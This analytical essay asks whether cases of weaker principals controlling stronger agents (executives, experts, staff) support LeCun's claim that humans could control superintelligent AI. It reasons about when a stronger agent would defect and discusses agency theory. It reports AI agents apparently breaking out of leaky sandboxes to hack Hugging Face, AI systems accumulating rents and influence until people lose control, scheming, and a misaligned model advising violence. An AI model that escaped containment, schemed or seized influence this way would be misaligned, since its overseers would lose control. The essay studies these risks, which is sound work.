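# Do the human cases of weaker parties controlling stronger ones depend on shared values and mutual dependence?

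## The claim that experts, executives and generals show weaker parties can control stronger ones

In most large institutions, some people give orders to others who know more than they do or who could overpower them. Shareholders direct executives, though few shareholders could run the company themselves. Patients rely on doctors whose judgement they cannot easily check. Civilian ministers with no military experience command armies that could imprison them. Many of these arrangements have lasted a long time, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken them as evidence about whether humans could control AI systems more capable than themselves.

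In these cases, the weaker party is the one who gives the orders. The stronger party carries them out, but has the knowledge, skill or force to disobey. A president is therefore the weaker party in relation to a general, even though the president outranks the general. Control means that the weaker party reliably gets the stronger one to act, or to refrain from acting, as it wishes. Defection is any use of the stronger party's advantage against the weaker one, from shirking and fraud to seizing power.

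### LeCun's staff argument

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued from such cases for years. In a social media post that The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported, written while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he conceded that AI systems will at some point exceed humans in every domain but denied that humans will lose their place at the top. He argued that intelligence is separate from the urge to dominate. In his account, humans have that urge, some more than others, because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Baboons and wolves have it too, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He added that even among humans, the smartest are not the ones in charge. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, yet the leaders still make the decisions, and most of the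 staff don't want the leader's job. LeCun proposed using this relationship as a model for AI: "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member."

At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2025, LeCun again said that people would be the boss of a superintelligent staff, and that designers would slowly build superintelligence so that its only aim was to carry out the tasks humans gave it (Entrepreneur, *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares scientists working with such systems to a PhD adviser working with a student, except that a student is supposed to become autonomous in the end. He says the systems may be better at research than the people directing them, but "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools to help themselves as a species and will keep choosing what to work on. A few months later,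 Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quoted him predicting that "everyone is going to be a boss" and that skill in managing humans will matter less once the staff consists of AI systems.

The staff examples are a kind of answer to a question from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with LeCun. In a podcast quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asks how many cases anyone knows of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one.

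LeCun has other reasons for calm, which the staff argument does not depend on. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction because current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report in the Korean outlet iNews24. He makes a bolder claim in the staff argument, that machines will be smarter than people but will obey them anyway. Human cases could be relevant only to this bolder claim.

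In LeCun's account, the clever staff member stays in line because he does not want to do anything else. Steven Levy of *WIRED* asked him why superintelligent computers would need people. In the part of the interview that AIPressRoom reposted, LeCun answered that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that people wrongly imagine AI systems with human motives. "We'll design them not to," he said. His engineering proposal, objective-driven AI, applies the same idea. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes an architecture that would permit only actions that serve specific goals, within guardrails such as subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules like not running people over. LeCun compares these guardrails to the drives that evolution built into animals.

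The restraint is therefore internal to the agent, and the leader in LeCun's example needs no payroll, court or bodyguard. His advice on running a research laboratory, also in LeCun and Manyika, is similar: recruit very good researchers, give them what they need, suggest a promising direction and then leave them alone. James Manyika, his interviewer, asked whether sufficiently capable AI systems should be treated the same way. LeCun said only if the field already had all its main ideas, which he doubts. They did not discuss whether the systems would stay loyal with so little supervision.

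Human staff, however, are constrained by their circumstances as well as their motives. A minister's adviser may be cleverer than the minister, but she draws a salary from the ministry and wants her colleagues' good opinion. She would face prosecution if she forged the minister's signature, and she has no armed force of her own. She can also lose her job. As Hinton put it, "an assistant is someone you can fire" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026). Nobody knows whether she would keep serving the minister without these incentives and constraints.

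This is the main objection to arguing from the human cases. If the stronger party obeys because it shares norms with the weaker one, fears punishment, needs other people and has nowhere better to go, then the cases show that a weaker party can control a stronger one under those conditions. They may show nothing about an agent in other conditions. LeCun could reply that AI systems will not need those restraints, since their designers will give them the right motives. But then the human cases would illustrate success without being evidence that it can be achieved, and the claim would depend on the designers' ability to give AI systems those motives.

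### Four restraints, and a distinction between goals and norms

Shared norms are rules that the stronger party follows because it thinks they are right or wants others' approval, even when nobody could punish it for breaking them. For example, a bookkeeper follows a shared norm when she reports an error in her own favour that no auditor would have found.

A sanction is a penalty for a defection that fails or that somebody discovers. The usual sanctions are dismissal and prison, though a failed coup may lead to execution by firing squad.

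Dependence means that the stronger party gets something from the weaker one, or from society at large, that it would lose by defecting. Unlike a sanction, this loss happens without anyone imposing it. A general whose coup scares off every foreign lender loses the loans even if the coup succeeds.

The fourth restraint is the lack of a good outside option. An outside option is the best life or position the stronger party could have without the weaker one's cooperation. A surgeon who has lost her licence in one country but can practise in another has a good outside option. A courtier whom everyone outside the palace detests has a poor one, so he will put up with a lot from the king.

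Dependence can go much deeper than pay. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and much less from brilliant scheming. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government that gives him his authority legitimate. If Patel is right, a staff member who outthinks everyone in the building would still fail by defecting alone, which would explain much of LeCun's observation regardless of what the staff want. A commenter under the essay replied that this may not apply to AI, because one model can run as thousands of nearly identical copies, which could give one another the cooperation that a human plotter has to win from strangers. The commenter does not show that the copies would cooperate. Still, the concern is the right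 one, since an agent that brings its own collaborators depends on fewer people.

Norm compliance is different from goal alignment. Goal alignment means that the stronger party wants the same outcomes as the weaker one. Norm compliance means that the stronger party refuses certain means, such as fraud or force, even if it wants different outcomes. A general who thinks the government's war is folly, but obeys because he believes soldiers shouldn't decide such things, is complying with a norm without sharing the government's goal. A campaign aide who wants the candidate to win as badly as the candidate does, but has no norm against stuffing a ballot box to achieve it, is more dangerous to an honest candidate than an indifferent volunteer.

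LeCun's design relies on both, with the objectives that people set meant to secure goal alignment and the guardrails meant to secure norm compliance. His comments on a recent incident suggest that AI agents can have the first without the second. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such agents are "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed test environments that were supposed to hold the agents, which he called leaky and horribly designed. If he is right, the agents pursued their assignment without the scruples that would keep most human employees from entering another firm's offices through an unlocked door. Employers do not have to confine their staff to prevent this.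 This is one person's interpretation of one incident, but it gives some reason to doubt the comparison between AI agents and staff.

The distinction also clarifies a common reply to LeCun. A commenter in the *LessWrong* thread *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* accepts that AI systems need not have an instinct for dominance, but points out that they could still seek it because power is useful for almost any objective. This argument applies to an agent that merely has no particular desire for power, but not to one that refuses on principle to seize it.

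### A condition for obedience

A little arithmetic shows how the restraints trade off against each other. Let q be the chance that defection succeeds, as the stronger party sees it, and G what the stronger party gains if it does. Let S be the sanction if defection fails. D is the dependence lost by defecting, and N is the weight of shared norms, which one can think of as the price in guilt or shame of doing the thing at all. For now the stronger party pays D and N whether it succeeds or not. Defecting is then worth, on average,

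q × G − (1 − q) × S − D − N

compared with obeying. The stronger party obeys when this is zero or less, that is, when

q × G ≤ (1 − q) × S + D + N.

The outside option has no separate letter because D already includes it. D is the difference between the stronger party's present position and the best one it could have without the weaker party, so a better alternative means a smaller D. Goal alignment has no separate letter either. It reduces G, on the left-hand side, because an agent that already wants what the weaker party wants gains little by overriding it. Norm compliance is N. In these terms, the *LessWrong* commenter's point is that an agent with no love of power can still have a large G.

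Take G = 100, S = 200, D = 30 and N = 50. These numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Chance of success (q) | Expected gain, q × G | Expected sanction, (1 − q) × S | D | N | Total restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 140 | 30 | 50 | 220 | obeys |
| 0.9 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | obeys |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2 | 30 | 50 | 82 | defects |
| 0.99, with no dependence | 99 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 52 | defects |

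When defection succeeds three times in ten, the expected sanction of 140 outweighs the expected gain of 30, so the stronger party obeys even if it has no norms and depends on nobody. At nine in ten, the expected sanction falls to 20 and the gain rises to 90. The stronger party then obeys only because its norms raise the total restraint from 50 to 100. At 99 in a hundred, it defects even with its norms intact, because the restraints total 82 and the gain is 99. If it also depended on nobody, the weight of its norms, N, would have to be at least 97 to prevent defection, nearly double its current 50.

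Harsher punishment does little to restrain the agent in the last two rows. To restrain it at q = 0.99 with the original D and N, the sanction would have to rise from 200 to 1,900, because the agent expects to suffer it only once in a hundred attempts. As q approaches 1, the expected sanction approaches zero and the condition becomes G ≤ D + N. An agent that is sure of winning will therefore hold back only if it shares the weaker party's norms, needs something from it, or has little to gain.

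That matters for LeCun's examples because the gap in ability between a minister and a clever aide is small, and the aide's chance of taking over the government by being clever is close to zero. The debate about superintelligence concerns much larger gaps. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's first chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a system 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field. That figure may not mean much, but a large enough gap would plausibly push q towards the bottom of the table, a range that LeCun's examples don't cover.

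Treating D as a fixed loss is also too generous. The general who depends on the government for his pay stops depending on it once he holds the treasury. If the stronger party can seize what it used to be given, it loses D only when defection fails, and the condition becomes

q × G ≤ (1 − q) × (S + D) + N.

At q = 0.9 the restraints now add up to 23 + 50 = 73, which is less than the gain of 90, so the agent that obeyed in the second row of the table defects. Dependence therefore restrains an agent less when the agent can take what it needs by force. A conqueror can seize gold and land, but it is harder to seize the willing work of people who know things the conqueror does not, and harder still to seize their respect.

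The model is crude in other ways. A cautious agent would give the sanction more weight than an average does, and a vain one will overestimate q. Many people also don't weigh N against the other terms. For an officer who finds a coup unthinkable, N is so large that the other terms never matter. It is hard to tell from the outside whether many officers are like that, or only believe they are because they have never had a q of 0.99.

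### Why obedience does not reveal its cause

That difficulty is general, because someone who watches a stronger party obey learns only that the right-hand side of the condition was at least as large as the left, not which term made it so. Suppose two executives have the same G, S and D as in the table, but one has norms worth 50 and the other has none. When the chance of success, q, is 0.3, both obey by a wide margin. They behave identically until q passes about 0.77, when the one without norms defects. The other obeys until about 0.93. If no executive ever gets a better than even chance, an observer could not tell the two apart even after decades of good conduct.

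The terms also tend to occur together. An executive in a stable country grew up among people who disapprove of theft. She can go to prison for it, she needs lenders and colleagues who trust her, and no other life open to her is as good as the one she has. Because every term is high at once, her honesty is evidence that the combination works, but very little evidence about any one term. The effect of sanctions is especially hard to see, because a penalty that deters everybody is never imposed, and to an outside observer deterrence looks the same as good character.

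The ordinary cases are weak evidence for either side of the argument about AI because different motives can explain the same behavior. LeCun thinks the loyal staff member doesn't want the top job, while a cynic thinks she is afraid of losing her pension. Both explanations fit what she does, but they lead to opposite forecasts for an agent with no pension.

The informative cases are those in which shared norms, sanctions or dependence is missing. If the stronger party obeys despite sharing few norms with the weaker one, sanctions and dependence can be enough. If it could defect without fear of punishment and doesn't, something other than sanctions is keeping it obedient. Failures are also informative, especially when one of these factors changed shortly before the stronger party turned, for example because the army that used to check the palace guard had left the capital. *'Godfather' of artificial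 intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025) is a pair of letters to the *Guardian* on Hinton's views, and Burt's letter brings up slavery and political oppression. These relationships involve few shared values, but most enslaved people were not the stronger party in the sense used here, because their masters had the weapons. The relevant cases are the rarer ones in which people under compulsion also carried arms or had knowledge their masters lacked.

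Such cases need careful interpretation because when one factor is missing, the others change too. A ruler who knows that his soldiers feel no loyalty to him will watch them more closely, pay them better or cut them off from anyone else who might take them in. If they then obey, the case shows that sanctions and dependence can replace norms when someone deliberately increases them to compensate, but not that their ordinary levels would have been enough.

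## Executives and shareholders

Shareholders own a large public company, but its executives know far more about it and handle its money every day. For half a century, economists have studied what keeps executives from abusing this advantage. Public companies also have to publish accounts, so there is better evidence about executives than about most other stronger parties.

Later work on this problem builds on *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976). A manager who owns a whole firm and spends $100 of its money on office furniture bears the full cost. If he sells 90% of the shares, the same furniture costs him $10 and the new shareholders $90, so he will buy furniture he would not have bought before. Economists call this an agency problem, with the shareholders as the principal and the manager as the agent. Investors who expect this extra spending pay less for the shares, so the manager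 bears much of its cost when he sells.

According to TheoryHub, an online guide to academic theories, Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing his own good conduct, and the loss that remains because their interests still differ. Shareholders who care only about money will therefore tolerate some waste and theft, because past a certain point stopping it costs more than it saves.

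Agency rent, a narrower idea, is the extra gain an agent makes because the one who hired it cannot see everything it knows and does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains hidden effort with the example of a gold miner, and the same odds can be used for a manager. Suppose that his effort raises a project's chance of success from one third to two thirds, and that he needs at least 30 to make the effort worthwhile. Owners who could watch him would pay him 30. Owners who see only whether the project succeeds have to offer a bonus for success. Working raises his chance of getting it by a third, so a third of the bonus must be at least 30, and the bonus at least 90. With a bonus of 90, a manager who works earns 60 on average. That is 30 more than he needs for the effort, and this extra 30 is his agency rent. It would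 vanish if he could pay 30 up front for the job. Rents therefore depend on what the owners can take from an agent as well as on what they can see.

### The tools owners have

Tying pay to results is the tool economists have studied most. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) added up all the links between American chief executives' wealth and their shareholders' wealth, including salary, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. For every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, the chief executive gained or lost $3.25. A chief executive who wasted $10 million on a jet would have lost $32,500. Most of the incentive came from share ownership, although most chief executives held a tiny fraction of their firm's stock. In a companion article, *CEO Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990), they pointed out that chief executives' pay varied no more than that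 of ordinary employees.

That estimate predates the boom in stock options. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman later estimated a stronger link between pay and performance, but Jensen and Murphy came to doubt that a stronger link was enough. After Jensen's death, Murphy wrote that the two of them had expected options to replace other kinds of pay. Companies added options on top instead, and the average pay of chief executives in the S&P 500 tripled after inflation in less than a decade. Executives also know things about the company that investors do not, such as whether it beat its profit forecast through good work or by manipulating the accounts. The share price jumps either way. According to Jensen, Murphy and Wruck, managers who manipulate the accounts to do this erode their organisation's integrity and destroy its value. Most of the companies in the scandals of the early 2000s, such as Enron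 and WorldCom, had relied unusually heavily on options, though Murphy does not claim that the options caused the fraud.

*Performance for pay?* gives another reason to doubt that owners can buy obedience with larger incentives. Firms whose chief executives were in the top tenth for pay went on to earn abnormal returns of about −9% over the next three years, and the effect was stronger where incentive pay was high. This is a correlation, and boards may be most generous when their shares are already overpriced. In the condition for obedience, shares and options increase what an executive loses if the price falls, but they also increase G, the gain from faking good results.

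Boards are supposed to catch the bad management that executive pay does not prevent. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations with outside owners survive partly because they separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. A chief executive can propose a merger, but the directors have to approve it, and they can dismiss her if it goes badly. But the directors get most of their information from her, so shareholders also pay outside auditors to check the accounts. A takeover can work even when the board fails to act, because if bad management depresses the share price, a buyer can acquire the company cheaply and replace the managers.

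*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) describes how specialist lawyers in the United States file suit whenever a large company's share price drops sharply, then search its reports for misstatements. Executives have a strong reason to settle, because their liability insurance stops covering them if a court convicts them. Every alleged fraud in the main dataset ended in a settlement, so nobody had to prove intent. The federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can bring its own cases, but from 2001 to 2014 it issued only about 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, against 220 shareholder class actions. It also failed to act against Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, after six substantive complaints. Prison is a severe sanction, but these figures suggest that few executives have much reason to expect it.

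*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on investors, the SEC and auditors. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward both made people more likely to report a fraud. An executive who wants to steal therefore has to worry about the accounts department as well as the auditor, and shareholders benefit from many people they did not hire to monitor executives.

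When a fraud comes out, the firm usually loses more because it depends on other people's trust than because it is fined. Dyck and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a detected fraud costs a firm 25% of its equity value, almost all of it because investors, customers and suppliers no longer trust the firm and demand better terms. Most of this loss falls on the shareholders. At Jensen and Murphy's rate of $3.25 per $1,000, the chief executive of a company worth $1 billion would lose about $800,000 when its shareholders lost $250 million, and she might well have gained more than that from the fraud.

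### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed

Reported frauds include only those that were caught. To estimate how many go undetected, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which led investigators to suddenly look much harder at some firms than at others. Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all its clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for problems because they might be blamed for missing them. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for frauds like Enron's.

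The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that fraud was exposed at 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients but only 2 in every 100 other firms. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients, then the other firms also had 6 frauds per 100, and ordinary scrutiny caught a third of them.

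The actual ratio depended on the type of misconduct:

| Type of misconduct | Cases found | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 0.29 |
| Accounts restated for more than clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud in shareholder suits | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because new auditors are good at finding accounting problems but have little chance of finding other misconduct, such as price-fixing. Combining the two rows gives a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that eventually came out. Dividing by 0.33 to include undetected fraud gives 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. Using restatements instead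 gives 41% of companies a year, but many of those misstatements were not serious.

Both assumptions can fail. The estimate of hidden fraud is too low if the extra scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, and too high if those clients were more prone to fraud to begin with. Dyck and colleagues checked the second possibility using eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounts from 1998 to 2000, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. In 2004–2006, when the suspicion had passed, former Andersen clients and other companies no longer differed significantly.

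The estimate is still uncertain. It rests partly on 21 auditor-exposed cases, and when the researchers left out communications and transport companies, the detection rate for those cases doubled to 0.59 and no longer differed significantly from full detection. The rate for restatements hardly changed. The 10% figure also applies a detection rate for accounting misconduct to a broader class of fraud. Using the rate for that broader class, 0.47, would lower the figure to 7%. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), a draft from nine years earlier, put the detection rate at one quarter and the share of fraudulent firms at one in seven. It seems safe to say that a large part of corporate fraud goes undetected, but the exact share is much less certain.

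Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud on this scale costs 1.6% of the total value of American public companies a year, or $830 billion in 2021. Shareholders keep investing anyway. Their control over executives is unreliable, but it is good enough to make owning shares worthwhile.

### Do incentives explain the honest majority?

If 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in a given year, there are two possible explanations for why the other 90% do not. The tools above may make fraud not worth the risk for most executives, or most executives may identify with the firm and its rules and would not cheat even if they could get away with it.

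Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, argued in 1991 that rewards and supervision could not explain how much effort employees put into their employers' goals. Orders rarely specify everything that needs doing, and workers in a dispute can slow down an airport by following every rule to the letter. He thought organisations work because employees take pride in them and come to think of them as "we". George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton put a similar idea into an economic model in 2005. In their model, workers who see themselves as insiders feel worse when they shirk, so the firm can get the same effort from them with smaller differences in pay.

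Suppose the manager with the bonus would feel shame equivalent to losing 15 if he shirked. A third of the bonus then has to cover only the remaining 15 of the 30 needed to offset his effort, so a bonus of 45 is enough. He earns 30 on average, which exactly offsets his effort, so his agency rent is gone and a modest norm has saved the owners as much as perfect surveillance would have.

The fraud evidence shows that incentives matter. Dyck and colleagues cite research finding that firms start more frauds during booms, when monitoring is weaker and the rewards for cheating are higher. The evidence also shows that identification does not restrain everybody, since a substantial minority of firms cheat, but it cannot show why the rest behave. If executives expect a one in three chance of being caught, q is about two thirds, and a sanction worth twice the gain is enough to deter someone with no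 norms. Many frauds would therefore not be worth the risk to an executive with a career, a reputation and a pension to lose.

The one-in-three detection rate is also an average over only the frauds that people chose to commit. Executives presumably cheat where they think they can hide it, so those who stayed honest may have faced a much higher chance of being caught. If so, their honesty is weak evidence about their norms. The share of firms that cheat also doesn't measure the share of executives who would, because a fraudulent company may employ thousands of managers who had no part in the fraud.

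A better test would be a fraud that almost nobody could detect, and backdating options came close. An executive who backdates an option pretends that the company granted it on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which makes the option more valuable. Until 2005, outsiders did not understand that companies were doing this. Dyck and colleagues cite a finding by Lucian Bebchuk and others that, at 12% of public companies between 1996 and 2005, chief executives or directors received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. If fear of detection were all that kept executives honest, one might expect more than 12%. This gives the norms explanation only some support, because some executives may never have thought of backdating and others would have needed help from colleagues who might talk.

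Managers' identification with their company can also fail to protect shareholders, because a manager can be loyal to the company and still break its rules. Olympus, the Japanese camera maker, hid a $730 million loss for about 20 years through accounting tricks and bad acquisitions. The acquisitions alone cost $300 million. The managers may have thought they were protecting the company. If so, their goals were in a sense aligned with the company's, but they didn't comply with its norms, and more pride in the company would have made them behave worse.

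Jensen had done more than almost anyone to promote incentive pay, but he later insisted that "integrity", which he distinguished from morality, belonged in every chapter of a book he and Murphy were writing about it. According to Murphy, they agreed that shareholders would gain if executives announced that their own stock was overpriced, or that they could not meet a forecast without cheating. They never found a way to make a pay package reward such announcements, so an executive who makes one needs some other reason. This suggests that shareholders have to rely on norms where incentives fall short, though it doesn't prove that many executives have such a reason.

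### The dispute over using this research for AI

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) used agency research to argue against a scenario from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as high reported profits or few complaints, while these measures match what people want less and less. Some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake, and people gradually lose control. Hanson read this as predicting agency failure on an enormous scale.

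Hanson replied that agents do earn rents, but that there is no reason to expect them to take everything. If AI systems make the economy twice as productive, it is plausible that people will get about twice as much and lose about twice as much to their agents. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who coordinate easily with one another. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. They usually model agents as perfectly rational, and in that sense infinitely smart, and still typically find "limited and modest agency rents and failures". Hanson doubted that even a child monarch would be better off with less intelligent ministers.

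Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied that kings have often lost their thrones to their own advisers, and that Hanson had drawn on economics rather than politics. The economic cases come from settings where strong institutions punish an agent who goes too far. On this view, the rents are modest because of the courts and the police, and Hanson's argument works only if somebody can still punish AI systems. Armstrong also objected to the point about intelligence. If every model assumes a perfectly rational agent, nobody has used the models to test what happens when agents get smarter.

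Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the principal-agent literature in 2020. They searched at length and asked several contract theorists, but found only two models in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The second assumption rules out by definition the danger that many AI researchers worry about most, that a system will do something harmful nobody had thought of. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its results, so findings about sales managers may not carry over to machines.

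They only partly sided with Armstrong. They thought that people would stop using AI systems if contracts with them proved unenforceable, so the assumption would mostly hold for as long as people used the systems. That seems too optimistic, since people might discover the problem only after they had come to depend on the systems. Their other point is stronger. Christiano told them that his scenario required only ordinary rents, which AI systems accumulate and later use to gain influence. Agency theory measures the rents an agent extracts while doing its job, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with them afterwards.

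Hanson replied that he had never claimed the literature was proof. He argued that anyone who thinks AI agents differ radically from all the agents economists have studied should show why. He noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers on the principal-agent problem. Every theory rests on assumptions that somebody can call unrealistic, he said, and people do not usually reject a theory for that reason. Human employers, he added, are also often unaware of what their agents might do. If models that leave this out were missing a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build better ones.

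Hanson is right that general complaints about assumptions prove little, but the manager with the bonus illustrates a more specific objection. He is perfectly rational but can only work or shirk, so making him cleverer changes nothing. If he could also forge the share register and take the company, he would gain 1,000. If the courts would certainly stop him, that option is worthless and his rent is still 30. But if he has an even chance of success and the penalty for failure is 100, seizing the company is worth 450 to him, more than any bonus the owners would want to pay. The modest rent therefore depends on the courts, and the 234,000 papers are evidence about AI systems only to the extent that something equally strong restrains those systems. Hanson can fairly ask his critics to show that such a restraint won't hold, and they can fairly ask him for one model in which it fails and the rents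 remain small.

More recent work on AI agents has not settled this, but it has clarified how they differ from human employees. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the rewards that developers use in training to a contract that cannot cover every case. It notes that most people dislike work, whereas developers might be able to design AI systems with no inclination to shirk, which would make much ordinary monitoring unnecessary. But developers cannot be sure what goals their systems have, while an employer knows roughly what a lazy employee wants. The paper cites an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

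In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful. They treat scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, as a standard agency problem with hidden actions and hidden information. They recommend the usual remedies of better monitoring, feedback based on results, and tests that separate agents with good motives from those that only appear to have them. In their example, a gold miner works hard once his employer offers $100 for a good find, which raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The offer works because the miner wants the $100 and cannot take the gold for himself.

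## Experts and the people they serve

A patient usually has less evidence for judging her surgeon than shareholders have for judging an executive. Shareholders can read the accounts, and an executive's hidden losses often come out eventually. If a surgeon recommends an operation and the patient recovers, she cannot tell whether she would have recovered without it. Economists call such services credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Even after seeing the result, the buyer cannot judge whether the service was the one she needed, and she often relies on the seller for the diagnosis.

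Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use a garage to explain how an expert seller can cheat. A mechanic overtreats by replacing parts that still work, undertreats by charging for a repair that is too limited to fix the car, and overcharges by doing the right repair but also billing for a filter he never changed. They cite an official American estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a finding that the markup on each drug influences what doctors in Japan prescribe, since they often sell the drugs themselves.

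A mechanic who bills for a filter he never installed has little to fear from sanctions, because q, the chance that defection succeeds, is close to 1. He won't lose the customer either, because she doesn't know he cheated her. If he is honest anyway, the most likely reason is that he thinks cheating is wrong. Credence goods such as car repairs are therefore a better place than the boardroom to look for the effect of norms.

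The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in a 1963 article on medical care that norms compensate for missing information. Patients do not know when they will fall ill or whether a treatment will work, and doctors know far more than they do about whether it will work. Ordinary markets work badly under these conditions, so other institutions develop to make trade possible. Society expects a doctor, unlike a salesman, not to advertise or compete openly on price, and to base his advice on what the patient needs, regardless of what he would earn from it. In Arrow's account, the patient is partly paying for this commitment, although she cannot verify it.

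Arrow explained why such norms would be useful but did not show that doctors follow them. The rules he described also benefit doctors. Milton Friedman had argued a year earlier that medical licensing kept doctors scarce and their fees high, and a ban on price competition could also keep fees high. To find out whether norms restrain experts, researchers have to vary the experts' opportunities to cheat and see what changes.

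### A laboratory market with and without safeguards

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play buyers and sellers for real money. Each buyer was equally likely to need a minor or a major repair, and did not know which. A sufficient repair was worth 10 points to the buyer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. The minor repair cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6. Sellers posted a price for each repair, and buyers decided whether to trade. The seller then learned what the buyer needed, and chose which repair to provide and which of the two posted prices to charge. Anyone who did not trade got 1.6 points.

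A purely selfish seller who faces no safeguards will always do the minor repair and bill for the major one. A buyer who expects this has an even chance of getting 10 points, which is worth 5 on average, so he will pay at most 3 in whole points. At that price the seller earns 1, less than the 1.6 she gets for doing nothing. Standard theory therefore predicts no trade.

Buyers traded 45% of the time, and 47% of those who needed the major repair got it. Among sellers, 27% provided the right repair in all 16 rounds. Dulleck and colleagues suggest moral norms, guilt or concern for the buyer's earnings as explanations. But some of these clean records may be due to luck. The average seller served about seven buyers, three or four of whom needed the major repair. If every seller had cheated at random at the average rate, roughly one in ten would still have finished with a clean record.

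The honesty was also selective. When a buyer needed only the minor repair and got it, sellers billed him for the major one 88% of the time. When a seller undertreats, he saves 4 points and the buyer loses 10, while overcharging only moves points from the buyer to the seller. Many sellers seem to have objected to undertreating but not to overcharging.

The researchers then tested four safeguards in every combination. Under liability, the software did not let sellers provide an insufficient repair. Under verifiability, sellers could bill only for the repair they had done. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them compare prices and then choose among four sellers. The table gives the results for each safeguard on its own. Gains are what buyers and sellers earned beyond what they would have earned by staying out.

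| Safeguard | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Undertreatment of buyers who needed the major repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible |

Only liability made the market work well. Reputation made buyers more trusting and reduced overcharging, but sellers undertreated buyers about as often as before, and buyers would still have earned more by staying out of the market. Competition lowered the average price from about 7 points to about 5 but did not make sellers more honest.

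Verifiability worked less well than liability, although theory predicts that it should work equally well. A seller who has to bill for the repair she did can post prices that earn her the same from either repair, such as 6 and 10, so that she gains nothing by cheating. Sellers posted such prices only about 4% of the time, and some cheated even then. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 points either way, but a buyer who needs only the minor repair ends up with 6 points if he gets it and 2 if he gets the major one. Sellers gave such buyers the major repair 38% of the time at these prices. Dulleck and colleagues think that these sellers disliked earning less than the buyer. If so, a sense of fairness can make sellers treat their customers worse.

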